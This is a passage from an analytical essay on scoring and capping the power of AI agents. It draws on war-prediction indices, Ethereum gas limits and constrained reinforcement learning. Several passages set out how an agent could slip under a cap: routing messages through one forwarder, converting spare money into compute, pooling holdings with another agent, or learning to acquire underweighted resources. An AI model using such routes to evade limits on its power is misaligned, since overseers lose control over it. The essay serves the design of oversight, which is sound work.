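Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, blames such rankings on gross indicators, which count what a country has without deducting what it must spend. People work and serve in armies, but a government also has to feed, police and protect them. He argues that power depends on net resources, meaning assets minus liabilities, and that gross indicators exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries such as China and India. Because historical data on these costs are scarce, he uses a proxy:

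GDP × GDP per head = GDP² / population.

A larger population therefore always raises a country's CINC score, but doubling the population without changing GDP halves its score on Beckley's index.

For example, suppose one country has 100 million people producing $1,000 each, and another has 20 million producing $5,000 each. Both have a GDP of $100 billion, but the second scores five times as high on Beckley's formula. Subtracting costs directly also ranks the second country higher. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter, describes a measure by Anders, Fariss and Markowitz that deducts the minimum cost of keeping everyone alive. If that cost is $700 a head, the first country has $30 billion left and the second has $86 billion, a ratio of about 2.9. The two methods give the same ratio only if subsistence costs about $833 a head.

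Britain and China are a good historical test. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that China's GDP in 1870 was 1.9 times Britain's, although Britain had defeated China in both Opium Wars. Applied to his estimates, Beckley's formula puts Britain ahead by 3.2 to 1 in 1870, but it puts China ahead by 2.2 to 1 in 1820 and the two level in 1850. The formula would therefore have given the wrong winner for the first Opium War, which began in 1839.

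Beckley finds that net measures predict the outcomes of great powers' wars and disputes over the past 200 years better than gross measures do. His formula also improved the fit of most of the recent studies he re-ran. But Henderson and Bayer (2018), in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, find that the side with greater military capabilities is more likely to win a war whether or not it is wealthier.

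Beckley chose the form of his score by reasoning and used outcomes only to check it. Others have since put his formula, a product, inside a weighted sum. The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026) applies the formula to GDP forecasts, rescales the results to run from 0 to 100, and gives them a weight of 0.83% in a larger index of power.

Agents have liabilities too. If P owes $15,000 of its $20,000 for software subscriptions, it has only $5,000 to spend freely. If P keeps its commitments, net holdings are a better guide to what it will do. The gross figure is safer for setting a limit, because a misbehaving agent could leave the bills unpaid and spend all $20,000.

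### Learning from disputes

Researchers usually compare two states, A and B, by the *capability ratio*, which is A's CINC score divided by the sum of both scores. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found this ratio "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how militarised disputes, in which states threaten, display or use force, end.

Carroll and Kenkel kept the data behind the ratio but dropped the equal weights. They trained machine-learning models to predict the outcomes of past disputes from each side's six components, entered separately. According to their *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, they first filled each gap in the data with several plausible values, then trained a group of different models on the completed datasets and combined their predictions.

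The result is the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, which gives the probability that A would win a dispute with B. It predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio. The ratio improves predictions very little, so ten times that improvement may still be modest. But both measures start from the same components, so the comparison shows how much information the equal-weight average discards.

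Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study with the DOE score and found, contrary to the original, that conflict is always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits holds most of the power. In 18 other studies, the DOE score usually improved the fit, including on data not used to fit the models.

*The Balance of Power and War* puts less emphasis on the differences between measures. It finds that the measures are all strongly correlated and predicts that switching between them will rarely change a result much. This is compatible with Carroll and Kenkel's findings, because two scores can agree about most pairs of states and still disagree about the close ones. Close cases matter most for a limit, because it has to separate agents just above it from agents just below.

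### A score for a pair

A DOE score describes a pair of states. It can't always be turned into one number for each state, because A might be likely to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. For example, a mountainous country might hold off a large army but lose to a neighbour with better aircraft.

Leaving stalemates aside, single scores can reproduce the odds in every pair only if the odds multiply, a condition that Carroll and Kenkel's method does not impose. For example, if A is a 2-to-1 favourite against B and B is a 3-to-1 favourite against C, A must be a 6-to-1 favourite against C. If the odds multiply in this way, each state can be given a strength, and the odds in any pair are the ratio of the two strengths.

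P and Q are unlikely to fight each other, so it is more useful to pair each agent with the defences it faces. Q's contacts may be enough to get a false invoice past a finance team that trusts its messages, but useless against a bank that requires a hardware key. P may be able to buy enough computing time to overwhelm a small website but not a large one. A company would need a score for each combination of agent and defence, and those scores would change whenever the company improved a defence.

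The same approach works for actors other than states. *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict* (Morelli, Ogliari and Hong, 2023) estimates the military power of ethnic groups in Africa and the Middle East from the outcomes of civil conflicts. The paper finds that the imbalance between a group's military and political power is crucial to whether it fights. Adding the two together would hide that imbalance.

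Unless its designers rule this out, a flexible model can fit noise in the data and give an agent a lower score for holding more of something. If the score is used to enforce a cap, an agent could then get under the cap by acquiring more.

### Scores that survive a change of units

Beckley's formula multiplies its components instead of adding them as CINC does, so its ranking doesn't depend on units, even without world totals. Measuring GDP in cents instead of dollars multiplies every country's score by 10,000 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

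Economists who study environmental indices have worked out when this is possible. Ebert and Welsch (2003), in *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität*, warn that many indicators in use can give contradictory assessments of the state of the environment. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, calls an index meaningful if its rankings don't depend on the units of measurement.

The general result comes from Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*. Suppose that all amounts are positive, that more of anything is better, that every pair of bundles can be ranked, and that tiny changes in a bundle never cause sudden jumps in the ranking. If each quantity has its own arbitrary unit, the only rankings that survive every change of units are those given by

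score = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ,

where the x's are the amounts and the w's are positive exponents. When the exponents add up to 1, this is a weighted geometric mean.

This is because a change of unit multiplies everyone's holding of a resource by the same number, which adds the same constant to the logarithm of each holding. The ranking must stay the same under any such shift, so the rate at which a rise in one resource's logarithm makes up for a fall in another's must be the same everywhere. Only a weighted sum of logarithms has this property, and that sum is the logarithm of the product above.

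Quantities that share a unit can still be added. At market prices, P's money and compute are worth more than Q's whether the totals are in dollars or pounds. The theorem also allows CINC and the IAEA's sum of fractions, because both add unitless shares. But unlike a product, those sums need defensible reference amounts.

For P and Q, the product with equal exponents gives

Q/P = (2,000/20,000) × (500/2,000) × (5/1) × (200/10) = 2.5.

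Q leads by 2.5 to 1 whatever reference amounts are used, because each amount appears in both products and cancels in the ratio. A small change to the money reference reversed the ranking in the equal-weight sum, but it can't do so here.

The size of the lead means little, since taking the fourth root to get the geometric mean reduces it to about 1.26 to 1. The order depends on the exponents. Raising the exponent on money from 1 to about 1.4 produces a tie, and raising it to 1.5 puts P ahead by 1.26 to 1. Changing the units doesn't help in choosing between 1 and 1.5.

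Products also imply exchange rates, but these depend on what an agent already has. With equal exponents, a second system would double P's score, as would another $20,000. A sixth system would raise Q's score by 20%, as would another $400. An additional system is therefore worth $20,000 to P and $400 to Q.

### When multiplying goes wrong

The United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, switched from an ordinary average to a geometric one in 2010. *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights* (Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge, 2019) lists the advantages of such a change: the index becomes more robust to rescaling, each further gain in one component adds less, and uneven results lower the score. Penalizing unevenness makes sense for development, since high incomes shouldn't fully make up for poor health, but it is dangerous for a limit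 on power because an agent with enormous access and very little of anything else gets a low score.

When holdings are multiplied, an agent with no money scores zero however much access it has. A common fix is to add 1 to every holding before multiplying, but this brings back the dependence on units that the product was meant to remove. Suppose an agent has no money, 500 GPU-hours, write permission on 20 systems and 1,000 contacts. P scores about 84 times as high as this agent if money is measured in dollars, but the agent scores about 11 times as high as P if money is measured in thousands of dollars.

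Multiplication treats all resources as complements. This works for the credentials and the persuadable administrator, whose combined effect a sum of fractions would miss, but not for money and compute, which can replace each other. An agent with $3,000 and one GPU-hour could spend half its cash on 500 more hours and multiply its score by about 250 without changing the total value of its money and compute.

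A company could add money and compute at market prices, then multiply the total by systems and contacts. Q would then lead P by about 13.5 to 1 instead of 2.5 to 1, mainly because P's large advantages in money and compute would count once instead of twice. CINC has a similar double-counting problem with its two population components.

Cooperation between agents is another difficulty, because P and Q could each be well under a cap that they would far exceed together. If they pooled their holdings, and none of their systems or contacts overlapped, the product of their combined holdings would be 69 times Q's own.

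### Outcomes for agents

Records of what agents have done could supply the exponents. Suppose the odds that an agent causes a certain harm are

odds = K × money^a × compute^b × systems^c × contacts^d.

Taking logarithms turns this into logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several factors affect a yes-or-no outcome. The estimates of a, b, c and d are the exponents of a product score. For example, if quadrupling an agent's contacts doubles the odds of harm, d is 1/2. Changing the units affects only K.

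The tests described so far can't provide these estimates. *SysAdmin* and Vending-Bench gave every model the same resources, so they don't show how differences in resources affect outcomes. A company could adapt the sealed tests for harm thresholds by randomly varying budgets, permissions and contacts at the same time and recording how often each agent caused the harm.

It could also record the size of the harm. *Predicting the costs of war* does this for states by fitting models to battle deaths in fatal disputes and wars between 1816 and 2007. The best model predicted deaths 25% better than a baseline that used no information about the countries, and 9% better than a linear model with the same inputs. Much of the variation remains unexplained, even with almost two centuries of data.

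Real incidents would be more convincing than simulated ones, but serious ones should be rare. If a company runs 30,000 agents and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the company would expect about three disasters a year. A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have about ten events per estimated weight, so fitting four exponents would take 40 disasters, or more than 13 years of records, during which the company would have replaced its models many times.

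A pattern across three disasters could also be due to chance. If half the agents can release payments and this has no effect on the risk, there is still a 1 in 8 chance that all three disasters will involve agents with that permission.

Researchers who study war also work with small samples. In *Fighting in the Shadow of Intervention*, Carroll trained models on 190 civil wars that began between 1946 and 2014 to estimate how likely outside powers were to intervene, and he carried the uncertainty in those estimates through to his later results. A company that did the same for agents would get a range of scores for each one, and many of those ranges would extend both above and below the cap.

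The weights may also differ between agents. *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict* conjectures that the causes of war have tiny effects for nearly all pairs of states but large, stable effects where war was already likely. Similarly, more contacts might make no difference for most agents but a large difference for one that can already release payments. A weight averaged over all agents would be close to zero, so the score would understate the danger from that agent.

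A weight fitted to past records can even have the wrong sign. Companies are likely to give the widest permissions to the agents they trust most and watch most closely. Those agents might have fewer incidents than others, which would make wide permissions look protective. Assigning permissions at random in tests would avoid this, but no company would do that with dangerous permissions for live agents.

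Using the score to limit an agent's power changes the data behind the score. Credit scores have this problem, because borrowers can improve their scores by spreading their spending over several cards, without becoming more likely to repay. If contacts had a high weight, an agent that messages 200 people directly could lower its score by messaging one manager who forwards everything to them. Its number of contacts would fall from 200 to 1, but its messages would still reach the same people.

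A company could get more data by fitting the weights to frequent minor incidents, such as unauthorised file changes or small overpayments, and then using the same weights for disasters. This works only if the same resources matter for both. An agent needs only a budget to overpay a supplier, but emptying the company's accounts may also require access to the payment system and a manager who will approve the transfers.

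## One limit or several: how Ethereum meters computing resources

Every score described so far produces a single number with a single limit. Ethereum has worked under this kind of limit since 2015. It is a blockchain, a shared record copied across thousands of computers, which also run programs for anyone who pays. Ethereum's developers originally measured computation, storage and data in a common unit, but since 2024 they have been splitting that unit into separate ones.

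### Gas and the 2016 attacks

People use Ethereum by sending transactions, which move money or run programs. Every 12 seconds, one computer gathers waiting transactions into a block, and the others rerun the block to check it. If checking a block takes too long, slower computers fall behind, so the rules have to limit the work in each block.

*Gas* is the unit of that work. Creating an account uses 25,000 gas and storing a new value uses 20,000, according to *EIP-8037* (Silva, Perez and colleagues, 2025), an Ethereum Improvement Proposal to raise both amounts. A block can contain at most 60 million gas. Users pay for gas at a price that rises when blocks are more than half full and falls when they are less than half full. The gas amounts are weights like those in a power score, so four new accounts count as much as five stored values.

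In September 2016, attackers exploited an operation whose weight was far too low. The operation, EXTCODESIZE, looks up the size of another program, which can force a computer to read from its disk. Disk reads are slow, but Ethereum charged only 20 gas for the operation. The attackers ran it about 50,000 times per block, which badly slowed the network. In another attack that autumn, they used a different low-priced operation to create roughly 19 million empty accounts, which every computer on the network then had to store.

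Developers responded in October with EIP-150, which raised the gas charge for EXTCODESIZE from 20 to 700. It also added a charge of 5,000 gas for the previously free operation behind the empty accounts, plus another 25,000 if it created an account. At the new rate, 50,000 lookups would use 35 million gas, several times the block limit at the time.

The repricing corrected particular weights, but a single limit makes any remaining error more harmful. Buterin explains in *Multidimensional EIP 1559* that if one operation takes ten times as long as its gas cost implies, an attacker can fill a block with it. If each operation instead had its own allowance of 100 milliseconds per block, the same error would add only 900 milliseconds. Similarly, data used about 3% of the gas in an average block, so a block filled only with data could hold about 67 times the usual amount.

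A company could make the same mistake with an agent. Suppose it means to allow access to ten systems and caps the total score at 1, but the score adds only 0.01 per system instead of 0.1. An agent that used none of the other scored resources could then access 100 systems. A separate cap of ten systems would prevent this.

### A separate limit for data

In spring 2024, Ethereum gave bulk data its own limit and price. The data comes in large packets called *blobs*, mostly from other networks built on top of Ethereum. A block could hold six blobs at first and nine by late 2025. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) then scheduled increases to 15 in December 2025 and 21 in January 2026. Developers could raise this limit without also allowing more computation or permanent storage.

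Separate prices for gas and blobs also matter, because demand for each can change independently. *Designs for EVM gas accounting in EIP-7999* notes that the price of blobs has at times diverged significantly from the price of gas.

### The largest-share rule

A single limit can be made safe, but at a cost in capacity. Lavee, Nisan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Blockchain Need Multidimensional Transaction Fees?*, work out how large that cost is. In their model, operation i uses an amount w_ij of resource j, and a block can use at most B_j of that resource. A single measure charges g_i for each use of operation i, and the charges in a block may add up to no more than 1. The lowest charges that guarantee every limit are

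g_i = max_j w_ij / B_j.

In words, each operation pays for the largest share it takes of any resource's capacity.

The proof first shows that charging operation i less than its largest share of any resource is unsafe. A block might contain only that operation, and someone could repeat it until that resource went over its limit while the total charge was still below 1. The proof then shows that charging the largest share is enough. Each charge is at least as large as the operation's share of every resource, so if the charges in a block add up to 1 or less, so do the shares of each resource.

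The IAEA's sum of fractions follows the same rule, charging each radioactive material for its worst scenario.

The safe measure wastes capacity whenever operations use different resources. If a block can hold at most 36 million gas and six blobs, the best single limit requires the fraction of the gas limit used plus the fraction of the blob limit used to be at most 1. A block with 18 million gas and three blobs is full by this measure, although it uses only half of each limit.

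With k unrelated resources, a single limit can allow only 1/k as many operations as the true limits do. Suppose each of k operations uses up the whole capacity of a different resource. The true limits allow all k operations in one block, but each has a charge of 1, so the single limit allows only one.

### Four operations and a game

Most real operations use several resources at once, which reduces the waste. Lavee and colleagues illustrate this with four operations and two resources.

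| Operation | Resource 1 used (capacity 15) | Resource 2 used (capacity 3) | Share of resource 1 | Share of resource 2 | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2/15 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2/5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose users want to run operation 1 fifteen times and operation 4 nine times. Together these need 120 units of resource 1 and 24 of resource 2, which is exactly the combined capacity of eight blocks. Their charges add up to 15 × 1/3 + 9 × 2/3 = 11, so the single measure spreads them over eleven blocks. The waste is a factor of 11/8, or 1.375. (The comparison treats operations as small enough to divide evenly between blocks.)

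To show that no other mix is worse, Lavee and colleagues use a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The first player picks an operation and the second picks a resource. The second player gains the operation's share of that resource divided by the operation's charge, which is the real capacity used per unit of charge.

| | Resource 1 | Resource 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Operation 1 | 2/5 | 1 |
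| Operation 2 | 3/5 | 1 |
| Operation 3 | 1 | 5/9 |
| Operation 4 | 1 | 1/2 |

The first player wants to pay as little as possible, so it looks for operations whose charges overstate the resources they use. Its best plan is to pick operation 1 with probability 5/11 and operation 4 with probability 6/11, which makes the average payment 8/11 whichever resource the second player picks. If it always picked operation 1, the second player would pick resource 2 and collect 1.

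The second player can guarantee the same amount by picking resource 1 with probability 5/11 and resource 2 with probability 6/11. Operations 1 and 4 then yield 8/11 on average, and the other two yield more. The value of the game is therefore 8/11, and the waste is its reciprocal, 11/8.

We can also use the second player's probabilities to show why the waste can't be larger. If we average the shares of the two resources that a block uses, with these probabilities as weights, the result is at most 1 for any block that respects both limits. Each unit of charge adds at least 8/11 to this average, so the total charge can't exceed 11/8. Lavee and colleagues prove that the same method works for any number of operations and resources, and a computer can find the value quickly.

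### One limit for P and Q

The result applies to agents if each extra dollar, GPU-hour, system or contact counts as an operation that uses only one resource. Suppose the true caps are the original reference amounts of $40,000, 4,000 GPU-hours, 10 systems and 400 contacts. A dollar uses 1/40,000 of the money cap and nothing else, so its charge is 1/40,000. The safe single measure is then the sum of shares from the first table of P and Q, which must not exceed 1.

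P scores 1.125 and Q scores 1.175, so both exceed this limit, although neither uses more than half of any cap. An agent at all four caps would score 4. The four resources are unrelated in this model, so the waste reaches its maximum, a factor of four.

Raising the limit to 4 admits that agent, but it also admits one with $160,000, four times the cap on money. The table shows the options in between, assuming that agents' holdings of each resource are independent and spread evenly between zero and the cap.

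| Limit on the sum | Agents within all four caps that it admits | Most money it permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | $40,000 |
| 2 | 50% | $80,000 |
| 3 | 96% | $120,000 |
| 4 | 100% | $160,000 |

A limit of 2 would admit P and Q. But it would still exclude half of the agents that stay within every cap, and it would let an agent reach twice any one cap.

### When one number is enough

A single limit wastes little when everything uses resources in similar proportions. If every operation takes equal shares of all resources, the waste disappears.

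Typical use can also waste less than the worst case. In another example from Lavee and colleagues, one operation uses only the first resource, one uses only the second, and one uses both equally. The worst-case waste is a factor of 2. If the operation that uses both makes up 80% of the total, and the other two make up 5% and 15%, the factor falls to 20/17, or about 1.18.

A company could get closer to this case by granting resources in fixed packages. Suppose it offers only two packages, one with P's holdings and one with Q's, and an agent can receive any multiple of each. Each package's charge is its largest share, 0.5, so P and Q both pass easily. The worst case is an agent with about 1.58 times P's package and 1.68 times Q's. It exactly reaches the caps on compute and access with a total charge of 1.63, so the waste is 1.63 instead of 4. But the guarantee fails once an agent spends its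 money on more compute or receives a permission outside its packages.

Real systems may also have fewer separate limits than their designers expect. Lavee and colleagues timed blocks on Reth, a program that many Ethereum computers could use to rerun transactions, and looked for the mixtures of operations it could process within 10 milliseconds. They paired addition first with writing to memory, then with writing to permanent storage. In both cases, the boundary of the possible mixtures appeared to be a straight line, as a single shared limit would produce. Reth runs operations mostly one after another, so total time may be the only limit. The test used one machine and left out the time a block takes to travel across the network.

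A blockchain can need a separate limit on data because blocks take time to travel between computers. Monad, a blockchain with rules similar to Ethereum's, allows 200 million gas per block and charges 16 gas for most bytes of data. Gas alone would allow blocks of about 12.5 megabytes, but Monad's network is designed for about 2 megabytes, so its developers added a second limit. Solana, another blockchain, already had a separate data limit, but it was too high. In August 2025, a user built blocks that computers could process in time but not pass on in time, and the next block was about 600 milliseconds late.

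The other argument for one number is simplicity. With one measure, whoever assembles a block can sort transactions by the price they offer per unit of gas and include the highest first. With several limits, finding the most valuable block becomes a much harder packing problem, and users have to decide how to bid for several resources at once. In the discussion of his proposal, Buterin accepts that complexity is a good reason to stop at about four resources.

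Most of these difficulties come from auctioning space in a block. A company that limits its agents doesn't run such an auction, and software can check four caps as easily as one. The company has to choose and update the four caps, but a safe single score needs the same four values as its reference amounts.

### A few groups of resources

A designer can compromise between a single limit and a separate limit for every resource by sorting resources into groups and using the largest-share rule within each. The most wasteful group then determines the overall waste. Finding the best grouping is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case. With only a few resources, a computer can try every grouping.

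Four resources can form two groups in seven ways. If money and compute form one group and access and contacts the other, P scores 1.0 and 0.125, and Q scores 0.175 and 1.0. Both pass, but each has one score exactly at the limit. Pairing money with access and compute with contacts lowers the highest score to 0.625, because neither agent has much of both resources in a pair. Either P or Q fails under any grouping that puts one resource alone and the other three together.

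Lavee and colleagues also consider measures that each cover parts of several resources. The best such measures are never worse than the best grouping, but there is no known efficient way to find them.

*EIP-8011* (Silva, Crapis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different way to keep one number. Ethereum would count gas separately for six resources: computation, access to stored data, block size, memory, growth in current data and growth in historical records. The resource that used the most gas would determine how full the block is. In a sample of 5,000 blocks, growth in current data used the most gas, at 30.2%, followed by computation at 26.8%. If that mix stayed the same, a block could hold about 3.3 times as much before any resource reached the limit. Silva and colleagues warn that the gas charged for lasting storage might then have to rise to stop that storage growing too fast.

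For agents, this method replaces the sum of shares with the largest share. P and Q both score 0.5, so a limit of 1 admits both. That limit has exactly the same effect as separate limits, but the score is a poor way to rank agents, as is the highest of several harm scores, because an agent at the cap on contacts with nothing else scores 1, the same as an agent at all four caps.

### Ethereum's next split

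*EIP-8037* applies the fullest-resource idea to two meters. One measures *state*, the current data that every full copy of Ethereum must store, and the other measures execution, which covers everything else in the gas limit. When developers raised the gas limit from 30 to 60 million, new state rose from about 105 to 326 MiB a day (one MiB is about a million bytes). At a limit of 200 million, Silva and colleagues estimate that state would grow by 387 GiB a year, enough to start slowing computers within a year.

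The target is 120 GiB of new state a year at a gas limit of 150 million. If state creation uses half the limit on average, it uses 75 million gas in each of the year's 2,628,000 blocks. Dividing the year's total gas by 120 GiB gives about 1,530 gas per byte. A new stored value takes up 64 bytes, including its key, so creating one would use 97,920 gas, about five times as much as now.

With a single meter, these higher costs would leave less room for everything else. With two meters, a block that uses 50 million execution gas and 55 million state gas counts as 55 million, so it fits under a limit of 60 million.

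Users would still pay the same price for both kinds of gas, which keeps the two linked. Elowsson and Buterin (2025), in *EIP-7999*, propose separate limits and prices for execution, blobs and the data attached to transactions. Users would keep a single budget, because they can spend the same money on any of the three. If F is the most a user will pay, l_i is the amount of resource i the transaction may use and b_i is its base price, the transaction can go ahead when

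b₁l₁ + b₂l₂ + b₃l₃ ≤ F,

provided the block has room for each resource. With three separate budgets, a jump in one price could block a transaction even if the user had offered enough money overall.

The splitting is still far from complete. The plan for the next upgrade, Glamsterdam, includes EIP-8037 but not EIP-8011 or EIP-7999 (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2024, *EIP-7773*). Those two proposals are still drafts, and the plan for the following upgrade doesn't include them either (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025, *EIP-8081*). Glamsterdam started running on Sepolia, a test network, on 6 October 2026.

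A second test, on the Hoodi network, was due later that month. Developers postponed it after the security firm ChainSecurity found projects that the new gas rules would make vulnerable. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) reports that the developers have since decided to go ahead on 15 December without changing the rules. The upgrade has no date yet on the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). Decisions on two possible adjustments to state gas will wait for evidence from the main network (Ethereum Foundation, *EF Protocol*, 2026).

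The delay shows how hard it is to change a measure once other software relies on it. Ethereum programs can check how much gas remains and pass a fixed amount to another program. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) describes a replay of past transactions under the new gas costs. Most were unaffected, and a higher gas limit fixed most of the problems. Some programs could still fail, often because they contain fixed gas amounts. EconoTimes reports one simulation in which a buyer received a digital collectible even though the payment to the project failed. A company could face similar trouble if it built its approval rules around one power score and later wanted separate limits.

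### When the true limits are not separate

The case for several limits assumes that each resource really has its own limit. Lavee and colleagues also assume that the amount of each resource an operation uses is known in advance, and that these amounts can be added to get the total. They point out that the sum can be wrong when computers process transactions in parallel, or when one transaction reads data that another has just loaded into memory.

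For agents, the first problem is that they can use spare money to buy compute beyond their cap unless the provider enforces it. At $3 per GPU-hour, P could spend its $20,000 to go from half the compute cap to more than twice the cap.

Complements are harder to handle. In the earlier example, access to 2 systems and 40 contacts was together enough to cause a $90,000 loss. These amounts are only 20% and 10% of the caps used here, so an agent with both would stay within the separate limits and the limit on the sum.

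The Reth test suggests a way to tell these cases apart. In a sealed environment, a company could give an agent different amounts of two resources and plot where a chosen harm becomes possible. If the boundary were straight, the resources would replace each other at a fixed rate, and one weighted limit would be enough. If it had a square corner, the company would need two separate caps. If it curved inwards, modest amounts of both would be dangerous together, and separate caps would have to be low enough to exclude those mixtures. In the example, a cap of one system would do this, but it would also stop an agent that needed two systems and had no contacts.

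## Training an AI with one weighted penalty or several constraints

A company can also try to limit an agent's power during training, by penalizing the agent for holding too much or making it impossible to do so. Flaws in the measure of power matter more here than they did with Ethereum's block limit, where one safe limit mainly wasted capacity. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns the most reward, so if a score gives some resource too little weight, the agent tends to learn to acquire that resource.

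### Two ways to write the objective

A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Let R(π) be the average task reward the policy earns, and h_i(π) the amount of resource i that it leads the agent to hold. With a weighted penalty, training looks for the policy that maximises

R(π) − [w₁h₁(π) + w₂h₂(π) + w₃h₃(π) + w₄h₄(π)].

The sum in brackets is a power score with weights w₁ to w₄. With constraints, training instead maximises

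R(π), subject to h_i(π) ≤ c_i for every resource i,

where c_i is the cap on resource i.

An agent trained with a single weighted penalty can still benefit from acquiring power if doing so raises its task reward by more than the penalty. Suppose training penalises Agent P at the rates in the first table, 0.1 per system and 0.0025 per contact. Four more systems and 190 more contacts would add 0.875 to P's penalty. If they also raised its task reward by one point, P would learn to acquire them, and would then have all of Q's access and contacts on top of its own money and compute. A cap of two systems rules this out, however large the task reward.

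Raising the weight on a power penalty only increases how much task reward an agent must gain for acquiring more power to be worthwhile. A weight can prevent every such acquisition only if the task reward the agent could gain is limited, and the designer has to know that limit.

### Exchange rates that come out of the solution

The usual way to train under constraints is to turn them back into penalties, but to adjust the weights as training goes on. These adjustable weights are *Lagrange multipliers*, written λ_i, and they are never negative. The agent maximises

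R(π) − the sum, over resources, of λ_i × (h_i(π) − c_i).

The training program raises a cap's multiplier whenever the agent holds more than the cap allows, and lowers it, though never below zero, when the agent holds less.

Suppose an agent with m thousand dollars and write access to s systems earns a task reward of 10 ln m + 4 ln s, so each extra dollar or system helps less than the one before. The caps are $20,000 and 2 systems. If the multiplier on access starts at 1, the agent does best with 4 systems, two over the cap. A program that adds 0.5 to the multiplier for each excess system raises it to 2, and the agent then does best with 2 systems.

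At the caps, extra money adds reward at a rate of 10/20 = 0.5 per $1,000, and extra access adds it at 4/2 = 2 per system. These rates are the final multipliers, which are shadow prices measured in task reward instead of dollars. Together they make one system count for as much as $4,000, an exchange rate nobody chose. If access became twice as useful for the task, its multiplier would rise to 4 and one system would count for as much as $8,000, while the agent's holdings stayed the same.

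Fixed weights of 0.5 and 2 would lead to the same holdings at first. The difference appears when the whole task becomes more rewarding.

| Task reward | Holdings with fixed weights | Holdings with caps |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $20,000 and 2 systems | $20,000 and 2 systems |
| Twice as high | $40,000 and 4 systems | $20,000 and 2 systems |
| Ten times as high | $200,000 and 20 systems | $20,000 and 2 systems |

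The company still has to choose the caps, but it can think about each resource in its own units.

### Outcomes that no fixed weights select

Weighted sums can reach only some of the best trade-offs, according to Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose three policies are available, each scored on the task and on restraint, meaning how much of the available access it leaves unused. One policy scores (1, 0), one scores (0, 1), and a balanced one scores (0.4, 0.4). If the task has weight w and restraint has weight 1 − w, the three totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the balanced policy never has the highest total, even though neither of the others beats it on both scores.

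Requiring restraint to be at least 0.4 can select the balanced policy, because only that policy and (0, 1) qualify, and the balanced one does better on the task. But training with multipliers alone won't find it, because at any moment the multipliers define a weighted sum. The balanced policy beats (1, 0) only if the multiplier on restraint is above 1.5, and it beats (0, 1) only if the multiplier is below 2/3. No multiplier meets both conditions, so training would keep switching between the two extremes.

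An agent can meet the constraint on average by choosing at random between the extremes. If it follows (1, 0) in 60% of its runs and (0, 1) in the other 40%, it averages (0.6, 0.4) and beats the balanced policy on the task, but it takes all the access it can get in 60% of its runs. A cap on power therefore has to hold in every run, whereas the standard methods enforce it only on average.

*Chebyshev scalarisation* can also find balanced policies. It scores each policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With equal weights and an ideal of (1, 1), the balanced policy ranks first because its largest shortfall is 0.6, compared with 1 for each of the other two.

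Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested both formulas on Deep Sea Treasure, a simple game in which a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasures lie further away and every move loses a point, so there are ten best trade-offs between treasure and time. They trained an agent for 400,000 steps at each of 11 weight settings and repeated the experiment ten times. They compared the results with Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of trade-offs instead of combining treasure and time into one number.

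| | Trade-offs found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |

The weighted sum found only two of the ten trade-offs, the nearest treasure and the furthest one. It still got 97% of the highest possible hypervolume, a common summary of how good a set of trade-offs is, so hypervolume hardly shows that the other eight are missing.

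Shah and Jeewa chose a version of the game on which they expected weighted sums to struggle, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is. In their second test, an agent collected three kinds of shape in four rooms, and the weighted sum did better than Chebyshev, finding 12 trade-offs compared with 9 when each used 64 weight settings. Pareto Q-learning couldn't handle a world of that size. Training with either formula also tended to lose good solutions found earlier in training.

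### Putting low impact first

Designers can also rank objectives in order of priority. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues tested this in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), using agents meant to do a task while changing as little else as possible. Each agent received one reward for the task and a separate one for its impact. The impact reward depended on how the state of the world had changed, so nobody had to list possible side effects in advance, and an agent could recover a penalty by undoing a change.

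In one small example world, an agent has to reach a goal beyond some doors. It takes 6 moves if it leaves the doors open, 8 if it closes them behind it, and 10 if it walks around them. If the agent loses one point per move, a weighted penalty makes it close the doors only if the penalty for leaving them open is more than two points. The designer would have to work out the routes to know this threshold. An agent that puts reducing its impact ahead of saving moves closes the doors without anyone having to find the threshold.

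Vamplew and colleagues compared several priority rules with an agent that learned from the task reward alone. They scored all the agents on a measure that the agents never saw, which also counted side effects that the task reward left out. The most useful rules had the agent first keep its impact within an acceptable threshold and then do the task as well as it could.

These agents could learn to balance the task and its side effects, but some stalled during training. While an agent is still trying random actions, every way of finishing the task can look too risky, so it stops doing anything useful. The experiments also showed that when estimates are noisy, a tiny error can push an action's estimated impact past the threshold, and the agent then rejects the action however good it is for the task. The same error would barely change a weighted sum.

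Earlier work that Tercan and Prabhu cite found that weighted sums do better than this kind of threshold rule when rewards arrive throughout a task, because the threshold rule can't account for rewards already received. This weakness matters for budgets because an agent with a spending cap has to know how much it has spent to tell whether another purchase is allowed.

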